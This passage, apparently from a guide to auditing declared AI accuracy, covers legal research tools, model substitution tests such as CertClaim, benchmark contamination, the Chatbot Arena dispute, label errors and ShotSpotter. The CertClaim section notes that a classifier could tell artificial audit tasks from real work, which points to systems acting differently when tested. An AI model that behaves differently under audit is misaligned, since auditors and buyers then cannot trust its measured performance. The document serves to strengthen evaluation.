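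When the team released its first results in May 2024, LexisNexis promoted them in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*. Critics objected that the researchers had compared two different kinds of product. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters complained that Practical Law was not intended for this kind of research. In one of the study's most striking examples, Practical Law accepted a question's false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, but a law firm's knowledge manager tried the same question on the Westlaw tool and got a correct answer.

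Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access. The Westlaw tool was about twice as accurate as its stand-in but hallucinated about twice as often. The refusal had therefore made the company's product look less accurate, but also less prone to hallucination, than it was. The Westlaw tool may have hallucinated so often partly because it wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a false statement.

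The results refute a promise of answers without hallucinations, since a few clear counterexamples are enough. They do not show that LexisNexis's narrower slogan was false. The company's chief product officer explained that "linked" meant users could open the cited document, and a link can work even if the document doesn't support the answer. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose challenging questions, and they say they were testing whether the problem had been solved, not estimating how often it occurs in practice. A lawyer therefore should not take 17% as the error rate to expect in daily work.

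The 17% figure also went out of date quickly. In the preprint of the study, Magesh and colleagues (2024) report that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during testing. They could not tell whether the underlying language model had changed or LexisNexis had altered its own software. LexisNexis then replaced the tested version with a new one in late April, before the figure was published.

Getting the large companies into public tests has remained difficult. The benchmarking company Vals AI evaluated Lexis+ AI for a report in February 2025, but LexisNexis withdrew it from the published sections. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a legal research comparison released that October, covered three smaller legal products and ChatGPT on 200 questions. All four beat a baseline set by human lawyers (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*). Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had not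 opted in. Another large provider, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, and told Legal Tech Monitor (2025) that the benchmark did not suit enterprise tools. That may well be true, but if providers can withdraw before publication, readers cannot tell whether a missing product did badly. Thomson Reuters (2026) has since described a large in-house benchmark with hundreds of tasks written by lawyers, but this is still a first-party check.

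### Detecting a substituted model

LexisNexis announced its new version, but a provider can change the model behind a product's name without telling anyone. Large language models are expensive to run, so a company that sells access to one can save money by serving a smaller model from the same family or a compressed copy that stores the weights with less numerical precision. The company may also substitute a model by mistake, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes.

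That paper gives a precise definition of substitution. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) the probability that the service does. The service is honest if the two are equal for every prompt, and a substitution has occurred if they differ for some prompt that users might send. The auditor can't see these probabilities directly, but if she has a trusted copy of the model, she can compare samples:

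1. She sends the same prompts to the trusted copy and to the service, and collects two piles of answers.
2. She measures how different the piles are. One common measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, adds the average similarity between answers within each pile and subtracts twice the average similarity between answers from different piles.
3. She mixes all the answers together, deals them into two random piles and measures the difference again. She does this, say, 1,999 times.
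4. If 19 of the random deals give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (19 + 1) / (1,999 + 1), or 1%. Below a preset level, usually 5%, she concludes that the two sources differ.

Two sources can give different answers for innocent reasons, even when both run the same model. A provider may add instructions to the prompt, turn off a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering, or change how randomly the model picks words.

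In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leads to false accusations. They ran Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download, as a coding agent in nine configurations based on its documentation and common practice. They applied six published detection methods. Some compare samples as above, while others look for characteristic wrong answers or tool preferences. Every method wrongly flagged the honest service in at least one configuration, and three rejected it in every audit when reasoning mode was off.

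Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because a larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, including an innocent one. Lu and colleagues used evidence from the agent's coding sessions to compare services with only the default configuration, and the average rate of false accusations rose from 24% to 37% when they used four batches of tasks instead of one. Allowing a larger difference before accusing a service doesn't work either. Three of the honest configurations were further from the default than three altered versions of the model, so a tolerance wide enough to accept the honest services also accepted all three altered versions.

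### Permitted deployments as part of the claim

Lu and colleagues' own method, CertClaim, makes the permitted deployments part of the claim, which becomes "this service runs Qwen3.5-27B in one of these nine configurations". The auditor runs the genuine model in each configuration to learn how it behaves. She then gives the service coding tasks and separate test prompts, and uses all the evidence to calculate a p-value for each configuration. She rejects the claim only if the largest p-value is at or below 5%, meaning that none of the permitted configurations can explain what she saw.

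CertClaim combines the evidence for each configuration before comparing configurations, which prevents a service from passing by matching different configurations on different kinds of evidence. Suppose a compressed model works through coding tasks much as the genuine model does with reasoning off, but its replies to the test prompts look like the genuine model's with reasoning on. The service would pass if each kind of evidence were matched to a configuration separately. CertClaim rejects it because no single configuration matches both kinds of evidence.

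The researchers tested CertClaim on eight models, including versions of GPT and Claude, in 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set. Its average AUC for separating substitutes from honest services was 0.992, while no earlier method exceeded 0.77. Its rate of false accusations was statistically compatible with 5% or less in all 18 combinations, which was the criterion for passing, although the measured rate was 7.1% in one of them.

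CertClaim was weakest at detecting models whose weights had been blended with those of a close relative, such as a predecessor. A provider can also send only some of its traffic to a cheaper model. When about a quarter went to a substitute, CertClaim detected between 71% and 100% of such services with one batch of tasks, depending on the model. Auditors should make their tests look like ordinary work, because a simple text classifier picked out more than 99% of the audits that used artificial coding tasks, but only about 1% of those that used real issues from the same software projects as other users' requests.

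*API-TAIL* (2026) targets partial substitution, in which a provider uses a different model to answer some of the requests. A legitimate change of settings tends to make all the answers more likely or less likely under the advertised model, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that remain unlikely across a range of settings. An accuracy test alone could easily miss this. If the advertised model is right 95% of the time and a substitute that is right 80% of the time handles a tenth of the requests, overall accuracy falls only to 93.5%.

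These tests also need a trusted source for comparison. For an open model, the auditor can download the weights. For a closed one, CertClaim's design uses the developer's service as the reference. This can expose a dishonest reseller but not a developer that quietly changes its own model. In the experiments, Lu and colleagues reached the five closed models through a commercial gateway, so those results assume that the gateway served the genuine models. An auditor can compare new answers with saved ones to detect whether a model has changed, though she may not be able to tell why. Cryptographic commitments and secure hardware can provide stronger evidence if the provider cooperates.

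A model's score depends partly on its settings, so even a perfect identity test would not confirm the accuracy figure. If the provider may run the model with reasoning on or off, the auditor should test both settings and report the results separately, or the provider should promise to use only the setting the auditor tested.

### Version records and when to test again

The auditor's report should identify the tested system well enough for a buyer to compare it with the one on offer. For a language model, it should record the release and settings from the written claim, the numerical precision, the date of any document database and the dates of the test. If the auditor has the weights, she can also record a hash, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. She should keep every answer, and the scores if she has them, because later checks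 will then take much less work.

The amount of re-testing should depend on what has changed, since repeating every test after each small update would be wasteful. The following is a reasonable starting point.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New, retrained or compressed model | The whole test |
| New prompt, reasoning mode or tools | The whole test, unless the auditor has already tested that configuration |
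| New operating point | Only the calculation, if she kept the scores |
| Updated document database | Questions affected by the new material, and a random sample of the others |
| Software fix that should not affect answers | A comparison of old and new answers to the saved cases |

The auditor can compare old and new answers to put an upper limit on the change in accuracy without checking which answers are right. If a new version of the melanoma detector gives a different answer on 40 of the 10,000 photographs, its accuracy on that set can't have changed by more than 0.4 percentage points. But its sensitivity could have changed far more. If the 40 include two of the 18 melanomas that the old version caught, and the new version catches no others, sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. The auditor should therefore look closely at any changed answers among the rare cases that matter most.

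The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A plan for the melanoma detector might allow retraining every year on new photographs if each new version reaches 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on a test set kept separate from the training data. A significant change outside the plan, such as adapting the detector for patients to use at home, would normally need a new application.

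Such a plan, like CertClaim's list of configurations, specifies in advance which changes are acceptable. However, the manufacturer normally tests each update itself. A hospital that bought version 2.1 because of an independent audit may therefore be using version 2.4 two years later, with only the manufacturer's evidence that it is still as accurate.

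## Finding test cases the provider has not fitted to

An auditor who has access to the right system still needs test cases that its provider has not used, because a system can do far better on familiar cases than on new ones. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), eight models normally got between 59% and 74% of the answers right on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers trained models directly on the test cases, the scores rose to at least 98.9% because the models had memorised the answers. Proving that a score is genuine does not help either, since a 2026 result shows that models with certified scores can fail on fresh data.

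A system can become fitted to a test set in three ways. The test cases may get into its training data, its developers may keep adjusting it to raise its score on the same cases, or the provider may test many versions and publish the best result. All three can happen without intent to deceive.

### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where many public tests appear with their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Its effect on a real model is hard to measure, because nobody knows how the model would have scored without it.

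*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) solved this problem by controlling exposure. The experiment used 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and the right answer depended on an invented fact that a model could not work out. One copy of each model learned the facts for half of the tasks, and another copy learned the rest. Each copy scored about 25% on tasks whose facts it had not learned, the same as guessing. Exposure raised the score by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks hardly changed the gain, and it was still 2.8 to 5.6 points after a deeper change to their structure.

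An auditor therefore can't clean a leaked test by paraphrasing it. She also can't correct a real score by subtracting 3 or 10 points, because the experiment used arbitrary facts and repeated each record 32 times in the training data.

### How reliable contamination detectors are

Several methods try to detect contamination from a model's behaviour. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models:

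- LLM Dataset Inference compares signs of familiarity, such as how predictable the model finds a text, between the suspect cases and similar cases that it has not seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same with artificial comparison cases, for auditors who have no unseen ones.
- CoDeC shows the model another item from the same test and measures whether its confidence falls. An extra example usually helps with unfamiliar material but can get in the way of memorised material.

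The detectors gave the right answer in 201 of 335 trials, or 60%. The results for OLMo 2, a model with published training data, show how they go wrong. Its developers had trained it on the practice questions of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, but not on those of two other benchmarks. LLM Dataset Inference flagged all three sets of practice questions as training data. This is probably because practice questions differ slightly from the official test questions used as the unseen comparison, and the method counted this difference as evidence of training. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12 of 18 trials and CoDeC in 9, while always answering "not trained on this" would have been right in 15.

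LLM Dataset Inference did much better, getting 28 of 32 trials right, when the comparison cases really were unseen and of the same kind. However, an auditor who has such cases and knows their correct answers can score the system on them directly. Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors and found that further training can weaken the signals until most detectors do little better than chance.

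Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data remain the best evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that an auditor who does use a detector record what it was looking for, what access it needed, how she calibrated it, how often it raises false alarms, and how long the test had been public by the model's training cutoff. A clean result applies only to the model she examined, because the developers of the next version may collect the test from the web.

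### The best of many attempts

Suppose a provider has 27 versions of a system, each correct on exactly 90% of all possible cases, and tests each version on its own random sample of 1,000 cases. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring version will score about 91.9%, although it is no better than the other 26.

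The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, averaging 0.56 standard errors for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. It is smaller if the provider tests all the versions on the same cases and the versions tend to make the same mistakes, because their scores then rise and fall together. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

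The versions usually differ in quality, so choosing the one with the highest score is a sensible way to find a good one. That score will still be partly due to luck, which can be corrected for by testing the chosen version again on fresh cases and publishing only the second result.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Chatbot Arena turns these votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry statistical model. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

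Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some providers could test many unreleased variants at once and did not have to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants then released one model, which took second place.

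The researchers simulated the benefit of such testing, but the paper reports the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. They also ran a real test by entering two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

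The Arena's operators first replied that they publish only the score of the model a provider releases. The blogger Simon Willison objected that this did not address the paper's point. A provider that releases its highest-scoring model benefits from selection even if nobody sees the other scores.

The operators gave a fuller answer in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that every provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. They also pointed out that the simulated gains depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would disappear as new votes came in. They added that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error.

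The operators are right that chance can explain the 17-point gap, but a provider can exploit chance differences between equally good models by choosing the one that scores highest. Each copy's score had a margin of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 such copies would score about 22 points too high on average. The operators' lower estimate would follow if scores based on 3,000 votes were about twice as precise. Inflation of 10 to 20 points therefore looks more plausible than 100, but in the Cohere experiment a 17-point difference was enough to move ahead of four models.

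Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. New votes reduce the part of the score due to luck, but if the Arena averages 2,000 of them with 2,000 from before release, about half of that part remains. Using only the new votes would remove it.

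The study also describes how providers can fit models to the Arena by training on its data, a problem that new votes would not correct. Google and OpenAI had each received roughly a fifth of all the Arena's data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the size of the gain may not carry over to human votes.

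### Tuning against the same test set

Repeated tuning can inflate a test score more than a single choice among finished versions, because each score influences what the developers try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an extreme example. Someone submits many sets of random answers to a yes-or-no test, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each case. With 1,000 submissions and a hidden test set of 4,000 cases, the combined answers would score about 61%. They would score 50% on new cases, because they contain no knowledge of the task.

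The usual guarantee for a test score fails here because it requires that nobody used the test cases to choose the system. If k systems are fixed before anyone draws a random sample of n cases, the probability that any of their scores differs from that system's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). With 10,000 cases, a single system's score is within 1.4 percentage points of its true accuracy with at least 95% probability, and the scores of 100 systems are all within 2.0 points with the same probability. The formula no longer applies once the results for one system influence the design of the next.

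Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, limits what developers can learn from each score:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and keeps the right answers secret.
2. A developer submits a version, and the organiser scores it privately.
3. If the score beats the developer's published best by more than one step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new best.
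4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best and reveals nothing else.

If the first version scores 90.0%, the organiser publishes 90%. If the second scores 90.6%, the developer again sees 90% and can't tell whether the change helped. If a third scores 91.4%, the organiser publishes 91%. The published score can change only a limited number of times, so the developer receives too little information to reconstruct the answers.

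The Ladder guarantees with high probability that the published score stays close to the true accuracy of the best version so far. After k submissions scored on n test cases, the maximum error is (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) up to a constant factor, so it grows very slowly with k. With ordinary scoring, the error can grow as fast as √(k/n). In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the rate from roughly 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4 by adding randomness. A developer with several accounts can weaken the protection, and according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

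These guarantees are too weak for checking a declared figure. For 100 submissions and 10,000 cases, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees, at 95% probability, only that the error is no more than about 15 percentage points, even with the best step size. The actual error is usually much smaller, and the Ladder showed only a small bias when Blum and Hardt simulated the random-answer attack. But an auditor who can get a fresh sample gets a far stronger guarantee from the ordinary formula.

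*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the reusable holdout, which fits an audit more naturally. The developer starts with an estimate of a system's accuracy, normally from the training data. If the score on the hidden cases is within a threshold of this estimate, the method returns the estimate. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and uses one unit of a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, and stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of questions it can answer accurately grows exponentially with the number of hidden cases, provided that only a limited number of the estimates are badly wrong. The estimate may come from any source, so an auditor could use the provider's declared figure.

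### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

In practice, researchers have reused test sets for years with less damage than the theory allows. ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, has only 50,000 test images, and researchers have published hundreds of results on them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compared many models on the original test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, and on new images collected in the same way. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. Newer models did not lose more than older ones, even though they had more opportunity to benefit from earlier scores. Most of the fall probably came from small differences between the old and new images, although the experiment could not rule out that years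 of reuse had inflated every model's original score by about the same amount.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test set throughout the competition, while another part is used only once, for the final ranking. The two scores were usually very close, and where the leading entries seemed overfitted, the effect was typically under one percentage point. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test cases and one with about 4,000 recordings from seven people.

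Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure how much deliberate tuning on the test set inflates accuracy. They compared choosing a model's settings on the test set with the usual practice of choosing them on separate validation data. With 30 combinations of settings to choose from, tuning on the test set raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, which has far fewer cases. The same model came first on all five benchmarks whichever data the researchers used. But when they tuned only one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival that should have ranked above them. The researchers tried settings at random, and a method that learns from earlier scores might inflate accuracy more.

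The damage may be modest for several reasons. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that if different models make mostly the same mistakes, choosing among them leaves less room for luck. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who only check whether a new version clearly beats the last one are already following something like the Ladder.

This evidence is more reassuring for someone who wants to rank systems than for an auditor. If every model loses 12 points on new cases, the ranking stays the same but every declared figure is wrong, whether the cause is reuse or a difference between the images. Kaggle's competitors also could not see the right answers, but a provider normally has the answers to its own test set.

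### Drawing a fresh sample

The safest course is to freeze the system first and choose the cases afterwards:

1. The auditor defines the population from the written claim and obtains a list of eligible cases.
2. The provider freezes the system, and the auditor records its version, settings and, if possible, a hash of its weights.
3. She draws a random sample from the list.
4. She runs the cases and keeps them, and the system's individual errors, secret from the provider.
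5. She retires the cases after the test.

For the melanoma detector, the list might contain every mole that worried a family doctor at any of 50 British practices during the audit period. A hospital's archive of removed moles would be easier to get, but it omits the moles that doctors decided not to remove. The auditor should also limit how many photographs come from one patient, because even 4,000 photographs would be little help in estimating the detector's accuracy on other people if they all came from seven patients.

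The order of the steps matters because the ordinary guarantee holds only if the system doesn't depend on the sample. Ideally the cases also date from after the freeze, since a photograph taken in June can't have been in the training data of a system frozen in May. If the system runs on the provider's computers, the auditor can't be sure it stays frozen. She can reduce the risk by running all the cases within a short time and repeating a few at the end.

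A simple random sample gives every eligible case the same chance of selection. This is awkward for rare conditions: in the invented test of 10,000 photographs, only 20 (0.2%) showed melanomas. A stratified sample solves this if the auditor draws more than the natural share from the rare group. Suppose the auditor draws 500 melanomas and 500 harmless moles from past records, and the detector catches 450 of the melanomas and raises 25 false alarms. She can read off a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, but she has to weight the groups by their real sizes before she calculates anything that combines them:

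| Measure | In the sample | Weighted to 0.2% melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 94.7% | 3.5% |

If a provider published the unweighted predictive value, the detector's "yes" answers would look 27 times as trustworthy as they are. Auditors can stratify by age, skin colour or camera type in the same way, so that no important group is missing by chance.

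Keeping the cases secret is difficult if the provider hosts the system, because the auditor has to send them to the provider's computers. The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that researchers should treat test data as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. On that view, an auditor can use each case for only one test of a hosted system. An auditor who has the weights can run the system on her own computers and keep her cases usable for longer. Once she retires the cases, she can publish them, if privacy allows, so that others can check her work.

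If the provider fails the test and changes the system, the auditor needs a new sample for the next attempt. She should also report how many attempts there were, including any with other auditors. A provider that commissions five audits and publishes only the best one benefits from selection, just as it would if it tested five versions of the system and published only the best result.

### Where to get fresh cases

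| Source | Main costs | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Expensive to build, cheap to run again | Can leak with each use, and outsiders can't check it for errors |
| Newly written items | Experts' time for every new test | May be easier or harder than the cases in the claim |
| Sample from live use | Establishing the right answers and protecting users' privacy | Available only once people use the system, and limited to the people who use it |

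Keeping a test set private can also hide its mistakes. Epoch AI kept most FrontierMath problems private, and a large share of the set turned out to be faulty. A second group of experts should therefore check the items before the auditor uses them.

Newly written items are useful for testing language models because almost any public question may have been in the training data. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, and LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new programming problems. If a system scores lower on new items than on old ones, the new items may be harder. The auditor can investigate by giving both sets to a second system whose training ended before the old items became public. If the provider's system drops by 12 points and the comparison system by 4, about 8 points of the drop remain unexplained, and fitting to the old items is a strong candidate.

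Test cases drawn from live use match a deployer's own cases most closely. A shop that already uses a refund agent could let the auditor draw 1,000 of last month's requests at random and have employees decide each one without seeing the agent's answer. The sample should include requests that customers abandoned and those that the agent passed to a person, because these could include many of the hardest cases.

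## Deciding what the right answers are

New cases rarely come with correct answers. Someone has to determine whether each mole was a melanoma, or whether each customer deserved a refund, and any mistakes they make can distort the measured accuracy. Even experts make such mistakes, as the faulty FrontierMath problems showed.

### What wrong labels do to a score

A label is the answer that the reference standard gives for one case. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions with true accuracy a, a share e of the labels is wrong, and the labellers' mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The system's answer matches the label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are always the same. Therefore:

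observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%, and a system that is right on 98% of cases scores 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%. A provider that correctly declared 98% would seem to have exaggerated by almost five points.

An auditor who knows the label error rate e can calculate the system's true accuracy as a = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e). She can estimate e by asking better-qualified people to recheck a random sample of the labels.

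Label errors distort measured sensitivity far more when the condition is rare. In the invented test of 10,000 photographs with 20 melanomas, suppose a random 1% of the labels are wrong. About 100 harmless moles are then marked "melanoma", and the detector's correct "no" on most of them counts as a missed cancer. Its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to about 19%, while its measured accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 94.1%. The auditor should therefore recheck every positive label, which is practical because there are only about 120 of them.

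### When the system and the labellers make the same mistakes

The formula doesn't hold if the mistakes are related. If a system and a set of labels are each right on 95% of cases, the system scores 90.5% when their mistakes are independent, 100% when they are wrong on exactly the same cases, and 90% when they are never wrong on the same case.

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the true accuracy lies within e of the observed accuracy, whatever the pattern of errors. A system that scores 98% when 5% of the labels are wrong disagrees with only 2% of the labels, so it must have repeated the labellers' mistakes on at least 3% of cases. Its true accuracy is between 93% and 97%. A score above 1 − e is therefore a warning sign, unless the test set is so small that chance could explain it.

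An AI system and the people who label its test cases are likely to make the same mistakes if the system learned from labels by those people, or by others with the same training. Shared mistakes are also likely when the labellers have only the information the system had, because both a detector and a dermatologist may miss a melanoma that looks harmless in a photograph. The best protection is evidence the system didn't have, such as a tissue sample or a year of follow-up.

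Labellers should also work without seeing the system's answer. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, describes research on fingerprint examiners who worked from algorithm-generated lists of candidates. The lists influenced the examiners without their noticing and could lead them to make more errors.

### Panels, adjudication and agreement

If the only available evidence is expert opinion, the auditor can ask several experts. When three labellers each err on 10% of cases, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong on 2.8%. Adjudication gives the same error rate with fewer labels: two people label every case, and a third decides only the 18% on which they differ. If the adjudicator is a specialist who errs on only 2% of cases, the error rate falls to about 1.4%. Most of the remaining errors are cases where the first two labellers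 made the same mistake, which the adjudicator never sees. Real labellers tend to err on the same hard cases, so panels reduce errors by less than these calculations, which assume independence, would predict. The auditor can estimate how much less by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of the cases on which the first two agreed.

The share of cases on which two labellers agree can look impressive for a rare condition. Two doctors who each call a random 5% of moles melanomas will agree on 90.5% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

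kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two doctors agree on 93% of moles, kappa is only 0.26, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two labellers and with missing labels.

Forensic scientists distinguish repeatability (whether an examiner reaches the same conclusion twice on the same evidence) from reproducibility (whether different examiners reach the same conclusion). Fingerprint examiners used to testify that their method left no chance of error. According to *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method*, research with 169 examiners refuted this, and groups of examiners disagreed on 45% of the more difficult comparisons. An auditor can measure repeatability with little extra work by including some cases twice without saying so.

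The cases on which experts disagree are often the hardest, so dropping them can overstate a system's accuracy. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 900 of 1,000 moles, and the detector matches 864 of those verdicts and 60 of the 100 majority verdicts on the others. Its accuracy is 92.4% on all the moles, but 96% if the auditor drops the disputed ones. If either verdict could be correct for each disputed mole, the detector's accuracy on all the moles could be anywhere from 86.4% to 96.4%. The auditor should report this range, separate scores for unanimous and disputed cases, and the experts' level of agreement before they discussed the cases.

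A verifier should be careful with claims that a system agrees with experts more closely than they agree with each other. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a language model's ratings of chatbot answers matched the average of three human ratings more closely than the individual humans matched one another. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that averaging reduces the noise in individual ratings. A fairer test takes each expert in turn and compares both that expert and the system with the average of the other experts.

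### Following up only the flagged cases

A clinic that uses the melanoma detector will normally investigate the people it flags and send the rest home. In the invented test, doctors would examine 517 moles, find 18 melanomas and never learn about the other two. They would calculate the positive predictive value correctly, but if they calculated sensitivity from only the cancers they knew about, they would get 100% instead of 90%.

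The auditor therefore has to follow up unflagged cases too. A simple random sample is inefficient when misses are rare. Checking 500 of the 9,483 unflagged moles gives only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the two missed melanomas. She can do better by sampling more heavily from moles that scored just below the threshold and weighting the results to correct for this, or by looking up every patient in a cancer registry a year later.

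Some providers count every case as a success unless a customer reports an error. The declared accuracy then depends on how reliably customers report errors.

### ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter listens for gunfire through microphones placed around a city. Software filters the sounds and estimates where they came from, and employees then decide, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. SoundThinking, the American company that runs it, claims 97% accuracy and a 0.5% false positive rate across all its customers. It says the figures come from police departments' reports.

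Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), which the company commissioned, covered about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021. It put accuracy at 97.69% and false alerts at 0.36%. Edgeworth started from the possible errors that police had reported and used the company's own conclusion about each. It therefore counted a false alert as correct unless the police recognised it, somebody reported it and the company agreed. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) used the same method and put accuracy at 97.63% for 2022.

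Edgeworth checked whether departments that rarely reported errors had inflated the result. Leaving out the tenth that reported least lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This shows that a few such departments did not produce the 97%, but the check can't detect errors that nearly all customers leave unreported. According to *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method*, the company responded to a subpoena by producing only 27 notices from 2020 in which Chicago asked it to reclassify an incident. Chicago's police responded to 41,830 alerts in 2020 and part of 2021. The Seattle Office of City Auditor's *Evaluation Considerations for Acoustic Gunshot Locator System* cites a vendor's report in which most of the jurisdictions studied did not reclassify alerts afterwards, and a survey in which seven jurisdictions put false positives at 3% to 50%.

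In June 2024, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* approached the question from the other side and counted the alerts that police had confirmed, for example through shell casings, victims, witnesses or video. In the months sampled, this was between 8% and 20%. The results for June 2023 were:

| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as a shooting | 122 | 13% |
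| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Total | 940 | 100% |

SoundThinking (2024) replied that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence". Revolvers don't eject shell casings, gunmen sometimes fire from cars or collect the casings, and witnesses often refuse to talk. The company also supplied recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it said even an untrained listener would recognise as gunfire. The police department added that its figures covered only the first investigation at the scene, and that later work might confirm more shootings.

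These are good reasons not to treat 13% as ShotSpotter's accuracy. But the company's own figure has the same problem, because the absence of a complaint is not evidence that an alert was right. SoundThinking says that residents fail to report 75% to 80% of gunfire. If so, the police can't know about most of the shots that ShotSpotter misses. The recordings don't resolve this, because the company chose them and a listener would be judging the same sounds that its employees had already heard.

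The New York data show only that the share of correct alerts was between 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was gunfire, and 95%, if all of them were. Even in the second case, 5% of alerts were false, ten times the rate SoundThinking claims, although one month of data from one city can't disprove an average across all its customers.

The city's contract did not measure false alerts at all. It required a score of at least 90% on this formula:

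alerts / (alerts + undetected shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other sounds)

False alerts count as alerts, so they raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, failed to detect 25 known shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78%. Sending 165 more alerts, all of them false, would have raised it to 90%. Nothing suggests that the company sent false alerts for this purpose, but the score doesn't justify the company's description of the contract as requiring "a 90% accuracy rate".

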